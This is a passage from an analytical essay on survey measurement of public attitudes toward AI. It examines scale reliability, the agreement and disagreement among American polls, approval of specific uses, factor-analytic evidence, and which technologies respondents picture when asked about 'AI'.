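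Olpak calls for more tests of measurement invariance, which check whether statements work the same way in different groups or countries. These tests could catch a shift that affects only a few statements. But if a definition lowered one country's answers to every statement by the same amount, the result would look like a real difference in attitude.

### Why consistent answers are weak evidence

Developers usually report a scale's internal consistency as Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. For k statements with an average correlation of r, and answers that vary about equally from statement to statement, it is:

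alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Alpha rises when answers to the statements correlate more strongly, and also when there are more statements. With an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 0.67 for two statements and 0.92 for twelve. Stein and colleagues report an alpha of 0.93 for the ATTARI-12. *A chatbot-based intervention with ELME to improve stress and health-related parameters* cites alphas of 0.65 and 0.66 for the ATAI's two short subscales in a German sample. Much of the difference between the ATTARI-12 and the ATAI subscales is due to length.

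A high alpha shows that answers to the different statements are correlated. This could come from the example of AI each respondent has in mind just as easily as from a general attitude, though people tend to assume it is the attitude. One respondent may answer all twelve statements consistently because they picture a chatbot throughout, and another because they picture a police camera.

Alpha doesn't separate variance due to general attitude from variance due to exemplars. Suppose that differences in attitude contribute 1 unit of variance to each statement, differences in exemplars contribute 1 unit, and random error contributes 2. Any two statements share the attitude and the exemplar, so they correlate at (1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5, and twelve of them have an alpha of 0.92. Alpha is still 0.92 if everyone has the same exemplar and attitudes contribute both units, or if exemplars contribute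 both units and people don't differ in general attitude at all.

Adding more statements to an attitude scale doesn't help show whether people hold a general attitude toward AI, because it averages out random error but doesn't change the example of AI each person has in mind. Repeating the scale a month later helps only if those examples have changed by then. A better test would give the same people definitions with very different examples and check whether they rank in the same order from least to most favorable.

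### Five surveys, one answer

Surveys of whole populations offer better evidence in one respect, because their questions do differ. Roser compared five American surveys, from Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. He used only probability samples and left out polls that anyone can sign up to answer. In one such opt-in poll that he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a probability sample, 3% agreed.

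| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | March 19–23 | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm than good, 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup and Bentley University | May 4–11 | 3,270 | More negative than positive, with 9% positive |
| Pew | June 22–28 | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 | More negative than positive |
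| Ipsos, for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | October 9–13 | 2,545 | 57% bad for society, 42% good |

Negative views of AI led positive ones by 15 points in the Ipsos survey, 21 in Quinnipiac's and 43 in Pew's, margins much too large for sampling error. Strong feelings were also mostly negative, with 17% of Ipsos respondents calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good". The pattern held in both parties in Pew's survey, where 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party was more excited.

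Roser concludes that the overall picture is consistent, and that is hard to dispute as a description of answers to general questions. He also reports that 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That figure is weaker evidence of a general attitude because the question introduces the idea of human extinction.

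The five questions probably didn't shift answers independently, which weakens the evidence from the surveys' agreement. If the shifts were independent, opinion were evenly balanced, and each question were as likely to push answers up as down, all five surveys would come out negative only one time in 32. But all five questions asked about AI in general, and they went to people in the same country, within seven months, who had seen much the same news. The pollsters varied what they asked about AI (whether it was exciting, harmful or bad) and let respondents decide what AI was. If many Americans now picture a rogue agent or a layoff when they read "AI", that picture would lower the answers in every survey. Averaging the surveys would remove the quirks of individual questions but not the effect of this shared picture.

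The consistency is also limited within the Ipsos survey, where respondents were about evenly split on whether AI was good for them personally. Defenders of a general attitude can fairly reply that this question is about people's own lives. If so, the attitude found across the five surveys may be specifically about AI's effects on society.

### Pew's question since 2021

The model should work well for a question that pollsters repeat for years, because a shift that affects every year's answers equally doesn't change the trend. Pew has the longest such series among these surveys. The figures up to 2025 come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), and the latest from Roser.

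| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally concerned and excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% |

Pew presents its results on the increased use of AI in daily life as one trend, although the question's wording changed once. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", right after a one-sentence definition. In December 2022 it switched to "artificial intelligence (AI)". In the 2025 questionnaire, the definition comes one question earlier, where Pew asks how much people have heard about AI.

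The new wording can't explain the 14-point rise in concern, because the surveys before and after the rise both used it. At most, it explains the changes between 2021 and 2022, when concern rose by 1 point and excitement fell by 3. "Computer programs" sounds tame, so dropping the phrase may have raised measured concern even as real concern was falling. Only a split-ballot experiment in 2022 could have shown whether the wording had this effect.

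People may also interpret a survey question differently over time, even when its wording stays the same. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks before Pew's December survey, and the chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. A respondent who thought of a voice assistant in December may have thought of ChatGPT the following August. The rise in concern between the two surveys could mean that people came to think worse of AI, or that they came to associate the term "AI" with something they liked less.

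The later results are easier to reconcile with a stable attitude. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned stayed between 50% and 52%. Over the first two of those years, the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% to 47%, and the products changed enormously. If answers depended heavily on the latest example, the share who were more concerned would probably have changed more. But people could have changed their answers in opposite directions, leaving the totals about the same.

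### Working for an algorithm

A 2023 experiment tested whether a fresh, personal example of AI changed people's views. The researchers hired American workers on an online platform and first asked them about using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. They then told each worker that either an algorithm or a staff member had judged which of two tasks suited them. Some workers got the task that paid $3, and others heard that they were less suitable and would get $1. In fact, the researchers had assigned people at random, and everyone did the same work.

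Four to seven days later, 1,502 workers answered a survey that seemed to come from a different employer. Those who had had an algorithmic boss supported algorithms in public policy neither more nor less than the others, even if the algorithm had turned them down for the better-paid task. Their views had not changed immediately after the task either. But people whom an algorithm had assigned were less satisfied and put in less effort.

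This result is a problem for the idea that answers follow whatever came to mind most recently, because a rejection by an algorithm is a very vivid example. The largest estimate of the effect was 0.010 on the researchers' scale, with a standard error of about 0.007, so an effect above roughly 0.025 is unlikely. By comparison, reading favourable expert comments about AI as part of the task raised support by about 0.044 relative to reading about fashion.

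The effect of those comments lasted for days and appeared among sceptics too, so these attitudes were not fixed. Defenders of a general attitude can accept this and say that people learned something relevant from the comments but not from one boss.

But the workers may not have connected an algorithm that hands out online tasks with one that decides on parole. The researchers consider this possibility, and some of their results suggest it. The comments changed opinions about food stamps, homeless shelters and enforcement against illegal building, but had little effect on opinions about parole or restraining orders. If the workers had a single attitude to algorithms, their opinions would probably have changed more evenly. The experiment also measured support for algorithms in a list of policies, which is narrower than an overall evaluation of AI.

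### Favourable and unfavourable people in every group

If a general attitude toward AI were part of a person's wider outlook, it should correlate with their other views. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, looked for this correlation in data from the World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using the answers about AI. One profile, for example, is made up of religious social traditionalists, and another of secular people who favour free choice in private life.

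Knowing someone's profile would barely improve a guess about whether they view AI favourably. Among people who gave an opinion, the favourable share ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across profiles. Profiles accounted for 0.70% of the variation between individuals.

People who thought that science and technology make the world better were more likely to call AI good for humanity. This belief was the strongest predictor in the combined data, and among the ten strongest in every country in at least some of the analyses. That fits the idea of a general attitude, though perhaps one toward technology as a whole. However, including the belief improved predictions only slightly. Given one favourable and one unfavourable person at random, the full statistical model ranked the favourable person higher about 77% of the time, compared with about 75% without the question about science and technology.

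Overall, 57.4% of those with an opinion called AI good for humanity, so the negative balance in Roser's five surveys does not hold everywhere.

The weak link with values removes one reason to believe in a stable attitude, because the answers don't seem to express a wider worldview. It doesn't refute the idea, since people can hold firm opinions that have little to do with their religion or politics, especially on an issue that parties have not yet fought over. Two people with the same values who disagree about AI may have different attitudes toward it, or they may have pictured different machines. Flanders and Nungsari had only one answer about AI from each person, which is too little to distinguish these explanations.

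## The view that people judge particular uses, not AI as a whole

On this view, people have opinions about particular uses of AI, such as screening job applications, checking medical scans or recommending films, and rarely about AI as a whole. A reason for disliking one use may have nothing to do with the others. An applicant may resent being rejected by software without an explanation and still be glad that software helps a doctor check their scan. A question about "AI" then produces an average of opinions about whatever uses respondents had in mind, and nobody knows how much each use counted.

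A question about "chemicals" would work the same way. Many people have firm views on pesticides and on anaesthetics, and if a pollster pressed them, they could probably say whether chemicals are more good than bad. But the resulting percentage wouldn't help anyone write rules for anaesthetics.

Few decisions are about AI as a whole. A city council decides whether its police may use face recognition, and an employer decides whether software may sort job applications. Proposals to halt the development of advanced AI are an exception. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) criticises existing research for treating AI as a single entity. Its survey asked 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight separate uses instead.

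### How far approval varies

Approval of AI in hiring can be much lower than approval of AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues, 2023) reports a June 2021 survey of 4,006 members of an online panel in eight European countries. Of these, 63.4% approved of AI in general. Approval was about 67% for AI in law enforcement and in environmental work, but only 47.3% for AI in human resources. The researchers also described two particular systems, and 58.3% of respondents felt comfortable with a smart meter that recommends ways to save energy, compared with 44.7% for software that screens résumés and picks who gets an interview.

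British workers liked the idea of AI selecting staff even less. For *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway asked 99 of them in May 2019 how comfortable they were with 42 uses of AI taken from newspaper stories. Sixteen were comfortable with this use, and 70 were uncomfortable.

People judge tasks differently even within "human resources". In *Looking towards an automated future*, Novozhilova, Mays and Katz (2024) asked 1,150 American adults between April and June 2021 to rate, from 1 to 5, their comfort with AI managing various tasks. The average was 2.67 for work schedules and 2.04 for firing people. Across the survey's eleven occupations, average comfort ranged from 2.13 for therapy to 2.92 for personal assistance. All these averages are below the midpoint of 3, perhaps partly because the survey defined AI agents as computers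 that act on decisions "they make by themselves".

The differences within medicine are larger still. In Schepman and Rodway's sample, 84 of the 99 workers were comfortable with AI that detects illness from the smell of a patient's breath, and 12 were comfortable with AI acting as a family doctor. Average comfort with each of the 42 uses mostly depended on how capable people thought AI was compared with humans, with a correlation of 0.83. But 71 workers thought AI was better than humans at using face recognition to fine jaywalkers, and only 37 were comfortable with this use. Those who objected seem to have had moral reasons, which wouldn't apply to a breath test.

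All of these figures predate ChatGPT, so the levels are out of date, but more recent figures vary just as much. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. In that survey, 74% accepted at least a small role for AI in weather forecasting, 66% in developing new medicines, 61% in identifying criminal suspects and 46% in mental health support. But 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, and 60% opposed a role for it in decisions about governing the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). Half of the same respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but nobody could have worked out the other figures from that one.

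### The general answer as a weighted sum

If each respondent thinks of one use, the average answer to a question about AI is:

general answer = sum over uses of (share of people thinking of that use) × (their average evaluation of it)

The shares are the weights, and they add up to 1. If someone thinks of several uses, their weight can be divided among them.

Many different sets of weights can produce the same total. The European figure of 63.4% could arise if 82% of respondents had law enforcement in mind and 18% had human resources in mind, since 0.82 × 67 + 0.18 × 47.3 is about 63.4. It could also arise if everyone thought of another use that 63.4% approve of. Equal weights are unlikely, because people know some uses much better than others. In the British survey, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits.

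The evaluation in the formula has to come from the people who are thinking of the use, and they may rate it differently from the whole sample. Police face recognition worried 39% of the British public, but 57% of Black respondents. If Black respondents are also more likely to think of face recognition when they read "AI", the whole sample's rating of it is too favourable for the formula. A researcher who multiplies published approval ratings by guessed weights assumes that the people who think of each use rate it the same as the whole sample does.

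### A trend without a change of mind

In this invented example, nobody changes their judgment of any use, but people think of hiring software more often in the second year, perhaps because of a scandal in the news.

| Use in mind | Favourable, both years | Share thinking of it, year 1 | Share thinking of it, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Reading scans | 70% | 30% | 30% |
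| Screening job applicants | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| **Favourable to "AI"** | | **67%** | **52%** |

A newspaper would report that support for AI had fallen by 15 points. That would accurately describe the answers, but not what people think of using AI in films, scans or hiring.

With the right data, a researcher can split any such change into two parts:

change = sum of (average share × change in evaluation) + sum of (change in share × average evaluation)

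"Average" here means the average of the two years. The first part is the change in people's opinions of the uses, and the second is the change in which uses come to mind. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

Suppose every use in the table also becomes 5 points more popular in the second year. The general figure is then 0.2 × 85 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.5 × 35 = 57%, 10 points lower than in the first year. The first part of the change is +5, because every evaluation rose by 5. The second part is −0.3 × 82.5 + 0.3 × 32.5 = −15. So people can like every use of AI better than before while polls show support for AI falling.

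To make this split, a pollster has to ask people in both years which use of AI they had in mind and what they thought of it. Pew's series on excitement and concern has no such question, so nobody can split its 14-point rise in concern this way.

Another American poll series allows a rough attempt at separating changed evaluations of particular uses from a changed mix of uses in people's minds. In a poll for Stevens Institute of Technology, Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 48% of 2,200 adults thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38% (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2023). The share expecting AI to have a positive effect fell by 7 points for national security and by 5 points each for personal safety and personal privacy. If those three were typical of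 the uses people had in mind, changed evaluations would account for 5 to 7 of the 10 points, and a changed mix of uses for the remaining 3 to 5. That assumption may well be wrong, because the 2023 report singles out those three as notable falls. Answers about future effects also needn't change by the same amount as answers about everyday life.

British attitudes toward particular uses of AI have changed. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about the same six uses in 2022/23 and 2024. The share of people concerned about using AI to assess welfare eligibility rose from 44% to 59%. Perceived benefits outweighed concerns for five of the six uses in the earlier survey, but for only three in the later one. The questions named each use, so a change in the mix of uses can't explain these shifts.

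### Why different averages don't rule out a general attitude

People who believe in a general attitude can accept nearly all of this. Suppose Ann gives speech translation 9 out of 10 and an AI doctor 5, while Ben gives them 6 and 2. Both rate translation 4 points higher, and Ann is 3 points more favourable to each use. A general attitude plus an adjustment for each use describes their answers exactly, however large the adjustments are. The test of a general attitude is whether the people who like one use also like the others.

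People's attitudes toward different uses of AI are related to a considerable extent. Schepman and Rodway sorted uses into those that involve large amounts of data or routine automation, such as translation, and those that need human judgement, such as choosing staff. People were much more comfortable with the first group (an average of 4.05 out of 5) than with the second (2.77), but the factors behind the two groups correlated at 0.64. Comfort with each group also correlated with the favourable half of their general attitude scale, at 0.65 and 0.68, and less strongly with the unfavourable half, at 0.46 and 0.36.

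Correlations between people's ratings of specific uses are better evidence for a general attitude toward AI than consistent answers to general statements. People answering general statements may picture the same machine throughout, which is less likely when one question is about a weed-pulling robot and the next is about an AI that checks contracts.

In Novozhilova and colleagues' survey, answers varied about as much between respondents as between tasks. The most and least acceptable of the fifteen tasks differed by 0.88 points. When the researchers averaged related tasks, the standard deviation between respondents was between 0.91 and 1.02. In the British data, people on lower incomes were consistently less favourable across the uses, which suggests a general attitude toward AI. But the difference between Black respondents and the general public over police face recognition has an obvious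 explanation in policing.

In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) report the result that fits least well with the view that people judge uses separately. In April and May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. They asked about AI in general and about six uses: policing, medicine, driverless cars, personalised content, weapons and the automation of work. The public's support for using AI, and for regulating it, was "largely similar across contexts". The students distinguished more sharply between uses. They strongly supported AI in cars, medicine and the automation of work, but were wary of weapons, predictive policing and personalised content.

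Part of the explanation may be the descriptions that respondents read. Each gave one sentence to a benefit and one to a worry, which could have made weapons and medical diagnosis look more alike. But the students read the same descriptions and still told the uses apart. It seems more likely that people who know little about a use fall back on a general impression of AI, and judge the use separately once they know more. *Adopting AI* (2023) offers a hint of this. In the surveys it used, from 2018 and 2020, people familiar with AI and similar technologies gave more support to every autonomous use tested except weapons. If knowledge does have this effect, a general attitude would have described the public of 2021 better than it describes people who now use AI every day. We can't tell from these surveys, though, because the students also differed from the public in age, income, sex and much else.

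The same study gives reason not to treat approval of a use as opposition to rules for it. People who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expected benefit did not drive their views on governance.

### Whether one dimension is enough

Researchers use factor analysis to find a small number of underlying dimensions that could produce the correlations among many answers. If one general attitude toward AI explained all of those correlations, a single dimension would be enough.

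Gnambs, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, tested this with 1,083 German adults in May 2024. Respondents rated three statements about AI at work, three about healthcare and three about education. The average scores were close together (2.36, 2.48 and 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 4), but individuals distinguished between the three areas, which a pollster looking only at the averages might miss. Scores for healthcare and education correlated at only 0.51, so one accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other.

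A model with a single dimension fitted the German answers badly, scoring 0.83 on a standard index of fit when the researchers wanted at least 0.95. The fit rose to 0.98 when they kept the general dimension and added smaller ones for healthcare, education, feelings and intended behaviour. In that model, the general dimension accounted for 67% of the variation that the nine statements had in common. Each side can claim support from this result, because one dimension isn't enough, but the general one accounts for more of the shared variation than all the others together. The 67% may be somewhat too high, because the scale uses nearly the same three favourable statements for each area, so people who tend to agree with statements get high scores in all of them. However, the researchers found little sign of this tendency.

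Other tests provide weaker evidence for a general dimension. Schepman and Rodway found that one dimension accounted for 48% of the shared variation in their general scale, well below the 85% they required before treating it as a single measure. They also removed 19 of the 42 named uses from their analysis, 13 because they had very low correlations with several others and 6 because they fitted neither group. The correlation of 0.64 therefore describes only the remaining 23 uses. Scantamburlo and colleagues also found an attitude dimension, but it covered only six of their ten sectors and excluded the question about AI in general.

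Novozhilova and colleagues report that one component explained 76% to 92% of the variance within each of three groups of tasks. This is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems, because they analysed the groups separately and so cannot show that one component covers all fifteen tasks. The percentages also look too high, since the groups' alphas of 0.89 or 0.90 imply roughly 65% to 77% for scales of four to six questions.

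Urbina and Smirnov (2024), in *The Nature of Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Among Mass Publics*, address the question most directly. They analysed more than 50 questions that Pew asked over 5,000 American adults in November 2021, mainly about social media algorithms, face recognition and driverless cars. They needed twelve dimensions to account for about 60% of the variance, and the correlations between attitudes were mostly low to moderate. Opinions on face recognition alone split into four dimensions, covering public surveillance, policing, commercial uses and worries about bias.

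Finding twelve dimensions is weak evidence against a general attitude, because the first dimension could still be much stronger than the others. One of the rules that Urbina and Smirnov used keeps any dimension that explains more variance than the average single question, which is 2% when there are 50 questions. If the first dimension explained 25% and the other eleven about 3% each, the rule would still keep all twelve, and together they would explain close to 60%. The number of dimensions also depends on the questionnaire. Pew asked many detailed questions about face recognition, and a survey with only one could not have found four dimensions on that topic.

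The split within face recognition is also a problem for the view that people judge particular uses. If "face recognition" is a mixture of policing, shopping and surveillance, an approval rating for it, like one for AI, depends on how much weight respondents gave each part, which is unknown. "Policing" could be divided again, into finding a missing child and watching a protest. Asking about specific uses reduces this uncertainty, but no natural level of detail eliminates it.

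### A result that would decide between the views

More correlations between people's general opinion of AI and their ratings of particular uses won't settle which comes first. The correlation will look much the same whether people form a general opinion by averaging their opinions of the uses they know or start from a general opinion and apply it to each use.

An experiment could change people's opinion of one use of AI to test whether they judge uses separately or rely on a general attitude. Researchers could show a random half of a sample a report that hiring software marks applicants down for gaps in employment, a fault that software for reading scans cannot have. Suppose the report lowers approval of hiring software. Approval of scan-reading software should then fall too if people rely on a general attitude, but not if they judge uses separately. A question about AI in general would be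 a poor test because the report also makes people think of hiring software, so approval of "AI" could fall under either view.

The experiment on online workers and algorithmic bosses came close to this design. The expert comments moved opinions of some uses together but barely changed opinions of others, such as parole, so whether opinions move together may depend on how similar the uses seem to the people judging them.

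## What respondents picture when they read "AI"

The three views differ on whether people who read the word "AI" are answering the same question. Someone who believes in a general attitude can accept that one respondent pictures a chatbot and another a robot, as long as the picture has little effect on the answer. On the other two views, the effect is large.

### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, compared with 8% for robots and science fiction. Pew had not asked this question before, according to *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Two earlier YouGov surveys, *AI Technologies* (2023) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), asked a similar question but gave people a list of answers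 to choose from.

| First thing that comes to mind | YouGov, August 2023 | YouGov, March 2024 | Pew Research Center, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | List of ten types | List of six types | Own words |
| Chatbots | 10% (customer support only) | 19% | 29% |
| Text generation | 13% | 12% | 6% (generative AI and language models) |
| Images | 5% | 9% | 7% (images and videos) |
| Robots | 20% | 21% | 8% (with science fiction) |
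| Virtual assistants | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| Driverless cars | 4% | Not on the list | Under 0.5% |
| Not sure or no answer | 18% | 13% | 8% |

Chatbots have probably partly replaced robots in people's idea of AI. The share of Americans who had heard at least a little about chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026. But the change in format could also explain much of the pattern in the table. A list reminds people of robots they might not have thought of, and "customer support chatbots" is a poor description of ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey, people answered in their own words before they saw the list, and YouGov reports that chatbots were already among the most frequent mentions, along with robots and virtual assistants.

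Even in 2026, only 42% of Americans named chatbots, images or generative AI when asked for a type of AI. The rest named something else or nothing at all. Some respondents (4%) gave a negative opinion of AI, which the question hadn't asked for.

Different groups also picture different things. In the 2023 survey, 21% of adults under 30 chose text generation, compared with 5% of those aged 65 or over. The gap by income was wider, with 25% of people with family incomes above $100,000 choosing it and 5% of those below $50,000. When a poll finds that older or poorer people are more negative about AI, the groups may therefore have been judging different technologies.

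People's descriptions were vaguer before chatbots became popular. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. The survey didn't define AI, after a definition made little difference to later answers in a pilot. Respondents often described computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian wrote, "Only thing that I can think of is chess playing programs." Among respondents, 40% had learned about AI from films and television, and only 13% from using products. South Koreans often mentioned assistants and home automation, and only 14% expressed worry, compared with 30% to 33% in Australia, Canada, France and the United States.

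### What people count as AI

People may count many things as AI that they wouldn't think of first. To study this, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *General attitudes toward AI*, randomly gave each of 2,000 Americans one of four terms ("artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") without defining it, and asked which of ten technologies use it. All ten use AI or machine learning.

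Among respondents given the term "AI", 64% ticked social robots, 63% virtual assistants, 56% driverless cars, 55% smart speakers and 54% autonomous drones. Fewer than half ticked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or recommendations from Netflix and Amazon.

According to the tests in *Appendix C*, the term affected the answers for all ten technologies except social robots. Compared with people who got "AI", those who got "automation" ticked about one more technology on average, and those who got "robotics" ticked about half a technology fewer. Because the terms were assigned at random, they must have caused these differences. A pollster who replaces "AI" with "automation" therefore changes what respondents think the question is about.

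Zhang and Dafoe offer three explanations for the low figures. The first is that some respondents weren't paying attention. Only 68% of those asked about "robotics" ticked industrial robots, and people who took an unusually short or long time over the survey ticked fewer items. The second is that others may not have known that a search engine uses AI. The third is the "AI effect", in which people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace.

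The AI effect matters for attitude surveys because it would remove AI's successes from what people count as AI, leaving only technology that is new and unproven. If people stop thinking of translation software as AI by the time they rely on it, their satisfaction with it never improves their opinion of AI.

By 2023, most Americans recognised many uses of AI when a pollster described them. In a separate survey of 1,000 people that August, 76% told YouGov that a chatbot answering customers' questions was an example of AI. The figure was 69% for a self-driving car and 63% for a tool that helps doctors analyse medical images. A fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep came last of ten technologies, with 46%.

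In the inclusion/exclusion model, whether an example produces assimilation or contrast depends partly on how typical it is, which a yes-or-no question can't show. Fortuna and Gorbaniuk (2022), in *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, measured typicality in Poland in 2020. They showed 173 IT professionals and 338 other people the names and photographs of 50 supposed examples of AI, from chess programs to cyborgs. Participants rated each from 1 (a very poor example) to 7 (a very good one).

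Driverless cars ranked first in both groups, but the groups often disagreed about the other items. Neural networks, the mathematical structures behind most modern AI, ranked 3rd among professionals and 43rd among non-professionals. Police robots ranked 11th among professionals and 2nd among non-professionals. Of the 15 robots on the list, 13 ranked higher among non-professionals. But Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, ranked 7th among professionals and only 30th among non-professionals, so science fiction alone doesn't explain what non-professionals pictured.

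Familiar technologies weren't necessarily seen as good examples of AI. Non-professionals knew car navigation and translation software better than anything else on the list, but ranked them only 27th and 34th as examples of AI. This fits the AI effect, in which people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace.

Ranks exaggerate the differences between the groups. Their average ratings for neural networks were 5.93 and 4.44, a gap of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale. The groups differed in gender as well as occupation, with men making up 84% of the professionals and 42% of the others. The photographs may have raised the ratings for robots, which are easier to photograph than algorithms.

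The example people rate as most typical of AI can also differ from the one they think of first. Poles rated driverless cars the best example of AI in 2020, but almost no Americans named them first in 2026. The country and year differ, but so does the task, since someone can judge a driverless car to be an excellent example of AI and still think of ChatGPT first. A pollster needs the typicality rating to predict the effect of mentioning driverless cars, and the first thought to guess what people have in mind when the question gives no example.

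### Tools, teachers and thieves

People who picture the same chatbot can still think of it in different ways. In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked about 1,000 Americans for a metaphor for how AI works. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into 20 groups. The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), then an assistant and a robot (8% each), while 0.5% of people compared AI to a thief.

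Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like rose by about a third. Comparisons with robots also became more common, which is another reason to doubt that chatbots have replaced robots in people's idea of AI.

Cheng and colleagues also report that metaphors became 41% warmer. They scored warmth with a language model, which rated the metaphor "It grinds my gears" as warm, so that figure needs some caution.

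Metaphors were only modestly related to trust in AI. The date, people's age, gender and race, and how much they used AI explained 12% of the differences in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21%. The link is also hard to interpret, because calling AI a thief, for example, is already a judgement of it. Cheng and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether metaphors affect behaviour. They also acknowledge that thinking of a metaphor first may have influenced people's answers about trust.

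### A rough check on the mixture

If answers about AI in general are a mixture of opinions about the uses people have in mind, we should be able to reconstruct the general answer from opinions about those uses. YouGov's 2023 survey allows a rough attempt, because the same 1,000 people chose the type of AI that came to mind first, judged the effects on society of each of the ten types, and judged the effects of AI in general.

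Weighting the ratings of the ten types by how many people thought of each gives 27% positive and 31% negative. Ratings of AI in general were 21% positive and 37% negative. Respondents rated most of the ten types more favorably than AI in general, including robotic automation, the most common first thought, which 30% rated positively and 28% negatively.

The mismatch may exist because people who think of robots first like them less than other people do. The roughly one quarter of respondents who chose "something else" or "not sure" could also explain it, but only if more than half of them were negative about AI and almost none were positive. It seems more likely that "AI" brings to mind something besides the ten products on the list, such as lost jobs or machines beyond anyone's control. Those who believe people have a general attitude toward AI could say these associations are that attitude,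 while their opponents could say they are one more picture that the list left out.

### Ipsos and Pew in 2025

In 2025, Americans appeared either evenly split on AI or heavily negative, depending on the poll. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, contrasts two results. In Ipsos's AI Monitor (2025), 42% of Americans said that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% said the reverse. In Pew Research Center's survey, 50% were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

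| | Ipsos | Pew Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | "Products and services" using AI | The increased use of AI in daily life |
| Kind of judgement | Benefits against drawbacks | Excitement against concern |
| Answer options | Agreement or disagreement with a favourable statement | More excited, more concerned, or equally both |
| Sample | The American part of a 30-country online survey | 5,023 adults from a probability panel |
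| Timing | Published in June 2025 | Interviews on June 9–15, 2025 |
| Result | 42% favourable, 41% unfavourable | 10% more excited, 50% more concerned, 38% equally both |

Timing is unlikely to explain much of the contrast, but any of the other differences might. "Products and services" suggests things people choose to use, while "increased use in daily life" could include things that employers or governments do to them. A habit of agreeing with statements would make the Ipsos results more favorable to AI. The Pew question also asks respondents to weigh excitement against concern. Ipsos asked about excitement and nervousness separately, and some respondents must have felt both, since its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that, on average across the 30 countries, 52% were excited and 53% were nervous.

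A third survey falls between the two. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to compare AI's benefits and drawbacks for society. 25% said the benefits were greater, 36% said the drawbacks were, and 20% thought they were about equal. The favourable share minus the unfavourable share was +1 point for Ipsos, −11 for YouGov and −40 for Pew. YouGov asked for the same kind of judgement as Ipsos, but about society rather than products, which may have lowered support for AI. YouGov also offered a middle answer and used a different sample, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. The three results could differ this much even if every respondent had pictured the same chatbot.

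### Interviews about what people had in mind

Second Raven argues that the contrast comes from what people have in mind. On October 30, 2025, the firm put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a futuristic AI unlike anything they used.

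The kind of AI people pictured mattered less than whether they considered its effects on society. Among the roughly 320 people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and 10% disagreed. Among the roughly 180 (36%) who considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. With groups of this size, chance can't explain the gap.

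However, this does not explain the contrast between Ipsos and Pew. Of the firm's respondents, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, so the firm did not reproduce the even split. A different mix of the two groups wouldn't have reproduced it either, because even if everyone had been thinking about society, only 39% would have disagreed, compared with 41% in the Ipsos poll. Also, nobody in the study answered Pew's question.

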